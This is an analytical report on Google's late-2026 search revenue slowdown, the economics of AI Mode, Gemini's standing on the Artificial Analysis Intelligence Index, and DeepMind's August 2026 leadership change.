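Weak demand for Google's search engine does not explain it. Pichai said queries grew faster than in any quarter for five years and credited AI, but he gave no figure. Without one, nobody outside Google can calculate how much revenue per query changed, but a few possible growth rates show how much the result depends on query growth.

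| If queries grew by | Revenue per query changed by | Paid clicks per query changed by |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | +4% | 0% |
| 12% | 0% | −4% |
| 15% | −3% | −6% |
| 20% | −7% | −10% |

Revenue per query also depends on how Google counts a conversation. Suppose a person choosing a hotel used to make two searches and now asks AI Mode four questions. If Google counts every question, queries have doubled, but the person still books one hotel. Revenue per query could then halve without Google losing any revenue. For an advertising business, revenue per purchase decision would be a better measure, but no company publishes it.

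Schindler told analysts that limited monetization in AI Mode had contributed to the slowdown. Google also gave other reasons, and Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, judged all but one of the reasons temporary. Schindler's statement is still strong evidence that AI Mode costs Google revenue, since executives have an incentive to tell investors that a new product is paying for itself.

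### The share fall of 29 October

Alphabet published these results after the market closed on 28 October. Its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading (Love and Alba's *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*, 2026), or by more than 11% according to Gerut. The Class A shares closed 12.6% lower the next day (Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years*, 2026), their worst day since the company went public in 2004. Other outlets rounded that fall to 12% (Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today*, 2026) or 13% (The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet's record plunge revives AI fears*, 2026).

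Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value, according to *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026). Growth of 15% would have produced about $65.05 billion, so Search revenue missed expectations by only $1.7 billion for the quarter. Investors must have changed their view of many future quarters, or been worried about something else too.

Investors also had other worries. Alphabet's total revenue came within $0.3 billion of forecasts because cloud revenue doubled, but spending on data centres and chips pushed free cash flow further below zero. Net income fell by 24%, mostly because Alphabet's shareholdings in other companies lost value, which has little to do with Search. Gerut quoted the investment manager David Wagner, who wrote of fears about "AI cannibalizing the franchise", and the analyst Luke Lango, who thought investors objected to how Alphabet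 was paying for its AI spending. One day's trading cannot show how much each worry contributed, so the fall is poor evidence of how much damage AI Mode has done. It does show how quickly investors reacted once growth in the main business slowed while the company was spending heavily.

### How AI Mode could slow revenue growth

A simple calculation shows how queries can grow quickly while revenue grows more slowly. All the figures in it are invented except the result. Suppose that:

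- total queries grow by 20% in a year
- an AI Mode query earns half as much as an ordinary query
- AI Mode's share of queries rises from 5% to 18%.

Let an ordinary query earn 1 unit of revenue. In the first year, 95% of queries earn 1 unit and 5% earn half a unit, for an average of 0.975. In the second year the average is 0.82 + (0.18 × 0.5), or 0.91. Revenue per query has therefore fallen by 6.7%, and total revenue has grown by:

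1.20 × 0.91 ÷ 0.975 = 1.12, or 12%

If AI Mode's share of queries had not changed, revenue would have grown by 20%, eight percentage points more than it did. AI Mode handles less than a fifth of queries.

Other assumptions also produce the reported 12% revenue growth. If queries grew by 15%, AI Mode's share would only need to rise from 5% to 10%. If queries grew by 20% but an AI Mode query earned three-quarters as much as an ordinary one, the share would have to reach 31%. The 12% figure is not enough to determine which case is closest to the truth, and ad prices and the mix of ordinary queries also changed.

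In this calculation, AI Mode slows revenue growth only while its share of queries is rising. If its share stayed at 18% in the third year and queries grew by another 20%, revenue would also grow by 20%, though the money lost in the second year would not come back. If people instead moved entirely to AI Mode and it still earned half as much per query, revenue per query would fall from 0.91 to 0.5, a further drop of 45%. Google's position depends heavily on whether it can improve AI Mode's ads before most of its users switch to AI Mode.

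Google is expanding AI Mode ads to more countries and introducing what it calls multi-turn ads in the United States, which can appear during a longer conversation. It went through a somewhat similar change in the early 2010s, when people moved from computers to phones. Ads on phones earned less per click, and for several years Google's average cost per click fell while its revenue kept growing. Phones had less room for ads but led people to search more often and in more places. The comparison is encouraging for Google, though people on phones still chose from a list of links.

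### When cannibalization still pays

A product that earns less can still be worth having if people would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Let *m* be the revenue from an AI Mode query as a fraction of what the same query would earn as an ordinary search. Let *p* be the share of those queries that would go to a rival if Google did not offer AI Mode. For every 100 queries that move to AI Mode:

- with AI Mode, Google keeps all 100 and earns 100 × *m*
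- without it, Google keeps 100 × (1 − *p*) and earns the full amount on each.

Offering AI Mode therefore pays when:

*m* > 1 − *p*

If an AI Mode query earns half as much as an ordinary search, Google gains only if more than half of those queries would otherwise have left Google. If it earns 80% as much, the share must be more than 20%. This applies Gilbert and Newbery's reasoning to individual queries.

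AI Mode may also lead people to ask questions they would not have asked before. If it adds *a* extra queries for each one that moves, and they earn the same amount, the condition becomes:

*m* > (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *a*)

If 30% of queries were at risk, AI Mode would have to earn more than 70% as much per query as ordinary search, assuming it generated no extra queries. With one extra query for every four that moved to AI Mode, the threshold would fall to 56%. If each AI answer also cost an additional 5% of what an ordinary query earns, the threshold would rise to 61%.

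Habit could matter more than either of these. A person who starts asking ChatGPT about history may later ask it about mortgages, so Google could also lose queries that AI Mode would never have answered. If each lost query led to the loss of one more ordinary query, Google would lose twice as much by holding AI Mode back. An AI Mode that earned half as much per query as ordinary search would then break even if 25% of its queries would otherwise have been lost.

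Whether the condition holds also depends on the query. In the insurance example from the first section, a search earned about 30 cents. At half that rate, Google would lose 15 cents on every user who would have stayed anyway, and someone comparing insurers may well want a list of them. On a question about a treaty, Google could lose only the cost of producing the answer.

#### What is not known

Google has not published *m*, *p* or *a*, nor AI Mode's share of queries, the growth rate of all queries or the cost of an answer. The statement that AI Mode monetizes at a lower rate is not enough to determine *m* either, because people use AI Mode for a different mix of queries. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an ordinary query earns 4 cents on average, and that people use AI Mode mostly for long research questions, which used to earn 2 cents and now earn 1.8 cents. AI Mode would then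 earn less than half as much per query as ordinary search, but Google would have lost only a tenth of the revenue on the queries that moved. If shoppers were the first to switch instead, the average would understate the loss.

Google can probably learn more about AI Mode's effect on search revenue than it discloses. It could withhold AI Mode from a random group of users and compare their searches and ad clicks with everyone else's over several months. The comparison would capture the combined effect of lower earnings, extra queries and early departures in one number. But the test would have to run for years to show whether people change their habits permanently, and by then ChatGPT and the other rivals would have changed too.

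Shi, Gu and Zhu's study of ChatGPT users provides some outside evidence about *p*. Its mixed results suggest that some queries are at risk, though perhaps only a small share. If the share is small, AI Mode must earn nearly as much as ordinary search to meet the condition, and Google says it does not earn that much. But the study could not measure what users would do if Google had no AI answers.

### Is Google protecting Search?

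Pedro Dias, a search consultant who once worked at Google, argued in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google* (October 2026) that the company's incentives favour protecting Search. The calculation above shows why this is plausible. When a query moves to AI Mode, the lost revenue appears in the next quarterly report, but no report can show that a user stayed because of the change. A manager with a revenue target would be tempted to keep AI answers away from valuable queries even when those answers would pay off over ten years, as Christensen's theory would predict. Investors added to that pressure on 29 October by reacting badly to a slowdown that Google had partly blamed on AI Mode.

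Google's behaviour since 2024 only partly fits this argument. At first it kept most Overviews away from shopping. Semrush, another seller of search-marketing software, tracked more than ten million keywords for its *AI Overviews Study* (2025) and found that 91% of the keywords producing an Overview in January 2025 were informational. By October that share had fallen to 57%, while the share suggesting a user was ready to buy or sign up for something had risen from 2% to 14%. Google was moving AI answers towards the queries that earn the most, although most of those queries still went to the ordinary results page.

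The new search box is harder to explain if Google was trying only to protect revenue over the next few quarters, because it encourages the long questions for which people use AI Mode, which was earning less per query at the time. Google may have expected ads in AI Mode to catch up sooner than they did, in which case the redesign was a forecasting mistake and is weaker evidence of the company's priorities.

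Fox has denied that AI conversations will end search. In May 2026 he told Smith that he was "incredibly excited about the future of search", and that people had turned out to care about accuracy and speed, as Google always had. ChatGPT's early success had surprised him because it was slow and often wrong, but he did not think Google should have released its own chatbot sooner. Smith concluded that it had been premature to describe Google as caught in an innovator's dilemma, citing total revenue of $110 billion in the first quarter.

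Fox was speaking five months before the slowdown, when Search was growing by 19%, so his remarks do not rebut criticism based on the third-quarter figures. Smith's evidence also looks weaker now, because total revenue includes the cloud business and grew by 25% in the third quarter, while Search grew by 12%. But 12% growth is not a collapse for a business that already takes in more than $60 billion a quarter, and Search grew more slowly than that in early 2025.

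In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025), Reid wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were relatively stable compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which users do not quickly return to the results page. She criticised outside studies for using flawed methods and for blaming AI features for falls in traffic that began before those features launched.

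Reid gave no numbers, but her claim can be true even if Pew and Ahrefs are right. If queries rise by 20% and clicks per query fall by 15%, total clicks still rise by 2%. Even with a stable total, a publisher whose readers mostly asked simple factual questions would lose traffic, while a forum or a specialist reviewer might gain some. A stable total is also not direct evidence about ads.

Publishers' losses could eventually hurt Google too. Richard Kramer, an analyst at Arete Research, told the New York Times that Google was "reducing everyone to raw data providers". AI answers draw on pages that other people write, and many of those people earn their living from visits. Fox replied that the web remains valuable for expertise and first-hand experience, because buyers want to hear from people who have used a product. That may be what readers want, but reviewers still need enough visitors to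 pay for testing products. If too few arrive, Google and every rival that searches the web will have less reliable material for their answers.

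## The Gemini models from late 2025 to late 2026

The Gemini models that write Google's search answers also compete directly with Claude and the models behind ChatGPT. In the year after November 2025, Google fell from first place on the Intelligence Index to well behind its rivals, then returned to first for less than two weeks. Its worst months were in the summer of 2026, when it promised a new flagship model but did not release it. Several of its engineers blamed weak coding, and one of them linked that weakness to Google's efforts to protect Search.

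The table compares Google's best model on each date with the best rival model on the same version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times.

| Date | Google's best model | Score | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | GPT-5.2, 73 | 0 |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | GPT-5.2, 51 | −3 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | +4 |
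| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 | GPT-6 Astra, 53 | −12 |
| 27 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | −8 |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | +1 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | −5 |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | −4 |

The September gap was probably wider than 12 points, because Claude Fable 5.1 had ranked above GPT-6 Astra at the start of that month.

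### Google's lead in the winter of 2025–26

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to aiscroll's *Google's Next Gemini Looks Imminent* (2026). Aigazine's *Google's Gemini 3 hits 73 points* reported that by the end of the year the model was tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for first place on the index, three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's code red that winter was a response to Gemini's rapid user growth as well as its test scores, according to Nolan.

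In January, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered. GPT-5.2 led on the new version, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The previously tied models were now three points apart, although only the tests had changed.

Google retook the lead on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* put the model four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at less than half the cost. It ranked first in six of the ten categories, including coding by agents. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Google charged the same price as for Gemini 3 Pro. Despite the February coding result, Google spent the summer trying to catch up on coding.

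### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google announced its next family of models at I/O, its annual developer conference, on 19 May 2026, and released the smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same day. Flash models are faster and cheaper to run than the larger Pro models. Google said in *Gemini 3.5* that everyone could use 3.5 Flash in the Gemini app and in AI Mode. It promised the flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June.

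Google missed its June date for releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro, then a second date in mid-July. By 10 August it had missed three deadlines, according to Nolan. Bloomberg had reported in July that coding was part of the problem (Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*). eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026), drawing on the same report, described a frantic effort at Google to fix it.

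Meanwhile, Google kept releasing small models. On 21 July it announced three, including a security model that only governments and trusted partners could use at first (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is launching three new AI models*). Gemini 3.7 Flash followed on 13 August, when *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (Axios, 2026) described Google as still trailing Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) counted it as the fourth main Flash release since May.

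Google does not appear to have released Gemini 3.5 Pro. When the first Gemini 4 model came out on 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) named February's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as Google's previous model above the Flash class. Google's releases since then belong to the Gemini 4 family. A Google spokesperson had told Nolan in August that the company was testing 3.5 Pro and working on the next generation, so Google probably decided that 3.5 Pro was no longer worth finishing.

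Google went more than seven months without a new large model while its rivals released several. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan in August that Google's strongest model at the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Comparing a small model with other companies' largest ones makes Google's research look worse than it was, but customers could not buy a large, up-to-date model from Google.

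### What coding agents do

A coding agent does more of the job than a chatbot, which returns code that the user has to test. Given a task such as fixing a bug, the agent reads the project's files, changes some of them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. One job can take dozens or hundreds of steps. The model does this through separate software that gives it access to files and commands. Anthropic's is Claude Code, OpenAI's is Codex and Google's is Antigravity.

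Small differences in reliability matter a great deal over that many steps. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the agent never notices its own mistakes:

- if it gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes 36% of jobs
- if it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it finishes 78%.

Real agents notice some of their mistakes, another skill that a single chat answer hardly tests. A model can therefore be nearly as good as its rivals in conversation but far behind them as an agent.

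The same method works for office tasks. Sorting a folder of invoices or turning meeting notes into a report also means opening files, using tools and checking the result over many steps. Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code to build Cowork, which lets people who don't write code delegate such tasks. OpenAI's Codex underlies its "super app", a single starting point for its AI tools. Nolan suggested that Google had not foreseen how much consumer products would depend on coding ability only a year later. Google had an obvious use for such an agent because it sells office software.

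Google's largest model was far behind its competitors on some tests before Gemini 4 Argon closed the gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60% in September, GPT-6 Astra 59% and Gemini 4 Argon 57%. Artificial Analysis described Argon's score as 53 points higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the February model that was Google's largest until Argon's release. The older model had therefore scored about 4%.

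Yet the same model had set a record in February on an earlier version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The later version is much harder, and the model's rivals in September were up to seven months newer, which partly explains the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash had also narrowed the gap before Argon arrived. It scored 73.7% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, about one point above GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Claude Opus 5, according to SiliconANGLE. Google chose the tests and produced the results itself, and the independent index still put 3.8 Flash at least 12 points behind the leaders.

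### Why Google fell behind on coding

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from Google's failure to make coding a priority. One of them said Google made the mistakes in the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals pulled ahead on coding and agents. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said, adding that the problem took months to notice and then became political.

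Google's spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, and said its teams were working on it. The reply, as Nolan reported it, did not address the claim about search traffic. Google's admission, the Bloomberg report and the test scores support what the engineers said about coding. The claim about search traffic has only one source, an anonymous person who spoke just after a reorganisation that had upset many colleagues.

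Google's releases fit that claim fairly well. The company released one Flash model after another while the flagship was delayed, and it needs a fast, cheap model to answer billions of searches. But Flash models also take less computing power to train and are easier to get right, so a lab without a search business might have released them first as well.

Christensen's argument about how a profitable firm divides its staff and money explains Google's neglect of coding better than Arrow's replacement effect does. In 2025 ChatGPT was the rival most likely to take queries from Google, and every improvement to Gemini's answers helped defend about half of Alphabet's revenue. No comparable business inside Google depended on a coding agent. The replacement effect doesn't explain the neglect because a coding agent takes no ad revenue from Search, so Google had as much to gain from a good one as Anthropic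 did. Concentrating on chat may have been right for Search, where revenue growth was still accelerating in early 2026, but wrong for Google's position at the frontier.

Another possible cause is a shortage of computing power, which Hassabis gave as a main reason for having a single model family. By August Google said it was already training Gemini 4, which must have competed with 3.5 Pro for chips. But a shortage would not by itself make a model bad at coding in particular, and Google presumably knew how many chips it had when it promised the model for the following month. A shortage may explain why the repair took so long, but there is little direct evidence that it caused the problem.

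Something may also have gone wrong in training. In May the launch was only a month away, which suggests that Google had finished most of the work and expected to make only final improvements. Laboratories develop much of a model's coding ability late in training, by having it attempt programming tasks and rewarding solutions that pass the tests. If 3.5 Pro responded poorly to this training, that could explain why Google missed one short deadline after another. The poor response would be the immediate cause of the delays, and the engineers' complaint would explain it, because a laboratory that started late on coding would have had fewer training tasks and less experience with them.

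Google was not neglecting research in general either. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in knowledge, scientific reasoning and physics, and The Decoder reported that its rate of made-up answers was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. These strengths are useful for answering search queries, which could mean that Search was shaping research priorities, though DeepMind had put great effort into science long before it had anything to do with Search.

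The speed of the recovery supports the engineers' account, because a company can change its priorities faster than it can build data centres. After coding became what another engineer called a "big focus", Google's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from about 4% to 57% with its next large model. A new generation of models would have brought some improvement anyway, so the recovery does not prove their account. The best-supported conclusion is that Google started late on coding agents. It is plausible but unproven that it did so to protect Search.

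### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. It scored 53 on the index, level with GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis put Google back among the top three laboratories. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the model eighth in the full ranking. Pichai had changed DeepMind's leadership eight weeks before the announcement, but training of Gemini 4 had already begun by then.

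Only selected users could try Argon at first. Google set the standard price at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and halved both for the launch. At standard prices, Argon cost 40% as much per token as GPT-6 Astra but about a fifth more per task ($3.98 against $3.26), partly because it generated more than twice as many tokens to reach the same score. With the launch discount, Argon cost about 40% less per task than Astra.

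Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, a few hours before Alphabet reported the slowdown in search revenue. In the announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu called the model Google's strongest and stressed its abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. It ranked first on the index, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, and scored highest on four of the nine tests (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

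Coding was no longer the obvious weakness. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index tests each model together with the software that gives it access to files and commands. Carbon in Antigravity scored 59, second to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, which scored 62. Carbon did less well on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, where models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot scored higher.

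Google first released Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders through what it calls the Fairwind Program, presumably so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the same model. On 10 November, Google opened it to developers, businesses and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, which starts at about $100 a month in the United States (Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Carbon's prices were the same as Argon's, including a half-price offer until the end of November.

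### The ranking from November to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 12 days after Google announced Carbon. Fable scored 65 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and took first place from Carbon. Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, so ordinary customers could never buy it while it ranked first. Fable's price per token was twice Carbon's standard price and four times Carbon's launch price.

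OpenAI moved into second place on 17 November. Its GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra's 57, or about 62. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it ahead of Carbon, at 60, and Claude Opus 5.5, at 59. Both of those models had gained a point since October without a new release, so a one-point difference means little.

Google responded a day later with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored 61 and took third place (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It replaced Argon in the Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Carbon's standard price, and can match Carbon's score at less than half the cost per task. Eight days after Carbon's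 public release, few customers had a reason to choose Carbon once the discount ended.

Neon also matched Anthropic's models on coding agents. It scored 59 on the Coding Agent Index in November, against 58 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and cost about half as much per task as either. Between October and November, Opus's score on the index fell from 62 to 58 and Carbon's fell from 59 to 55, so Neon's 59 in November is a better result than Carbon's 59 in October.

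In early December, the laboratories' best models were still Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in that order. Google was four points behind the leader, down from eight the day before Carbon's release. Over the whole year, it stayed near the top except for a long period in the spring and summer. Because Google's customers choose a model and then build products on it, that period may have hurt the company more than its brief lead helped.

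### What the Intelligence Index measures and misses

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October, the day before Carbon's announcement. Version 5 uses nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The questions or answers for 60% of the score are private, which makes it harder for a laboratory to train a model on the test. The firm said it changed the index in September partly to prevent such gaming and to drop a science test that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

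The choice of tests affects the ranking as well as the scores, so a laboratory can gain or lose several places in a month without releasing anything. On the version in use in late September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. GPT-6 Astra had scored 61 on an earlier version at the start of September (Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026)).

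#### Guessing

One of the tests asks factual questions and counts how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. It is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. In the September results for Argon and GPT-6 Astra, 100 questions would have turned out roughly like this:

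| | Correct | Wrong guess | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7 or 8 | 42 or 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Argon gave fewer correct answers than GPT-6 Astra but gave wrong answers less than half as often. Someone checking the dose of a medicine would probably prefer Argon, while someone looking for ideas to verify later might prefer GPT-6 Astra. The low rate of wrong answers is especially valuable to Google, which held back its early chatbots partly because it feared they would give wrong answers under a trusted name.

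The hallucination rate counts for 5% of the index, according to Artificial Analysis, and this small component decided who came first in October. Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it did not get right, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%. Carbon's advantage from this part of the score was therefore:

(0.89 − 0.50) × 5 = 1.95, or about 2 points

Its total lead was one point. Removing the component and scaling up the other weights to compensate would have put Opus ahead by about a point. Both results are defensible, because whether guessing should count against a model depends on what the user wants it for.

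#### Cost and speed

The index score doesn't include the cost of using a model, which Artificial Analysis reports separately as the average amount it paid per test task. All prices below are standard prices.

| Model | Score in November | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 |
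| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | About $0.94 |

(The last figure is calculated from OpenAI's saving of about 85% on GPT-6 Astra's cost per task.) Fable scores four points higher than Neon but costs four times as much. It also takes about 44 minutes per task, compared with 21 for Neon and 36 for Carbon. Fable's price per token is twice Carbon's, but each task costs more than three times as much, so comparing token prices understates the difference. Franzen pointed out that retries and human corrections also add to the cost.

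Google's models seem cheap compared with Anthropic's, but not with OpenAI's. GPT-6.2 Sol scores four points lower than Neon and costs about a seventh as much. Just before Neon's release, Artificial Analysis found that the models with the best scores for their cost all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. None were Google's, even though Google designs its own chips.

Every headline score also comes from a model running at or near its maximum effort, which means it writes a lot of reasoning before it answers. Many users will never see that level of performance. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 instead of 58, at a tenth of the cost.

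#### Working with the model

A model can also score well and be unpleasant to use. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what users asked for, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do to make its new models "nice to work with". Such opinions are harder to measure than test scores, but they affect which model people pay for.

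#### The models that answer searches

First place on the index has little direct effect on Google's free search answers. Index tasks are much longer than ordinary searches, so their cost is a poor measure of what a single answer costs. But a model that writes and reasons at such length would be too slow and expensive for most queries, which earn a few cents at best. Google added Carbon to AI Mode in November, but only for adult AI Ultra subscribers, who must select it from a menu and have a daily limit (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

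In May, Google gave everyone in AI Mode 3.5 Flash. For the search business, the quality of answer Google can produce for a fraction of a cent is therefore a better measure than its rank on the index. Steady Flash releases in the summer of 2026 may have helped Search even as Google fell down the index. Hill-Smith told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without being at the frontier. That view is reasonable for Search but weaker for coding and office agents, where customers pay for the model's ability to finish the job.

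## The change of leadership at Google DeepMind in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, with Gemini 3.5 Pro more than a month late, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory he had run since 2010. Jeff Dean and three other senior engineers left Google the same day. Google released the first Gemini 4 model eight weeks later and was back near the top of the Intelligence Index by November. The change of management may not explain the recovery, because the man who took over from Hassabis had already been running much of the Gemini work when it went wrong.

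### What changed on 5 August

Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced the changes in memos to staff.

| | Until 5 August | Since 5 August |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, and chief AI architect, under Pichai | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind, and still chief AI architect, under Pichai |
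| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist | Left to start a company |

Google did not appoint a new chief executive of the laboratory. DeepMind had never before had a chairman separate from its executive leadership, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Hassabis also continues to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and said he would spend more time there.

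Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and the development of Gemini (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He told staff that his main concern was a clear path to delivering the planned Gemini models, and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would work on research and strategy related to the effects of artificial general intelligence on society, and would have few direct reports (*Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*).

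Kavukcuoglu was little known outside the laboratory. He was born in Turkey, studied at New York University under the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and had spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team. He led the work on DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and on WaveNet, which generated realistic speech (The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*).

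The arrangement was still in place in late November. According to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, Kavukcuoglu's second job, as chief AI architect, helps him coordinate chip design, the cloud business and the main products, and settle competing demands for Google's TPU chips. He said he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis had shifted his attention from frontier language models to other fields.

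Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news, according to Cai, or about 5%, according to Nolan. That was roughly a third of the fall after the October results. The drop cannot show what investors thought of Kavukcuoglu, because they learned about Hassabis and Dean at the same time and may also have taken the news as a sign that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in worse trouble than Google had admitted.

### Why Hassabis gave up the post

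Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out. They said he had been handing Gemini and consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti interviewed him in June and found him uninterested in discussing Google's AI products, including the successful ones.

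Part of this account rests on events from well before the delays, though people close to an executive have an obvious reason to say that he left willingly. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, a new post reporting directly to him, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Reuters also reported that Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California for the job and remained DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro eleven months later, so it cannot have invented the handover to explain the model's failure. Martin Peers of The Information thought the August news didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had been running DeepMind day to day.

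The handover had been under way for a year and could have ended at any time, but it ended during Google's worst summer since ChatGPT came out. Many outsiders took it as a judgement on the delays. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, argued that Google needed to catch up on coding while Hassabis cared more about other research, such as world models, which learn to simulate an environment (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*). One of the DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan thought the trouble with the models might have sped up changes that were already coming. Google did not connect the reshuffle with the delays, but Pichai told staff that they had to "accelerate all this work".

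Google promoted Kavukcuoglu even though, a source told Axios, he had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis had. That makes the change hard to explain as punishment for the late model. The delays explain the timing better than the choice of person. Pichai may have wanted one less layer of management between himself and the people building Gemini, whatever he thought of Hassabis's performance.

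Commercial priorities probably mattered too. According to Cai's source, senior leaders in Google's cloud business, which sells Gemini to companies, welcomed the appointment. Kavukcuoglu had worked with them more than Hassabis had, and they expected him to steer Gemini towards products. Reuters reported in 2025 that some colleagues thought Hassabis often put science ahead of making money, and that he had made winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives. His allies at Google rejected the criticism.

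The least supported account of the change is that senior leaders fell out. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that people close to DeepMind "suspect a fallout between the top brass", as quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026). According to The Next Web, Hassabis had demanded and won more control after Gemini's image generator failed embarrassingly in 2024, and Kavukcuoglu may later have outmanoeuvred him. The Next Web called this informed speculation, and no named person has confirmed it.

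#### From London to Mountain View

Three engineers told Nolan that the reshuffle moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They also thought the lack of a new chief executive meant that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a small step in a long trend. Another said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time.

A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

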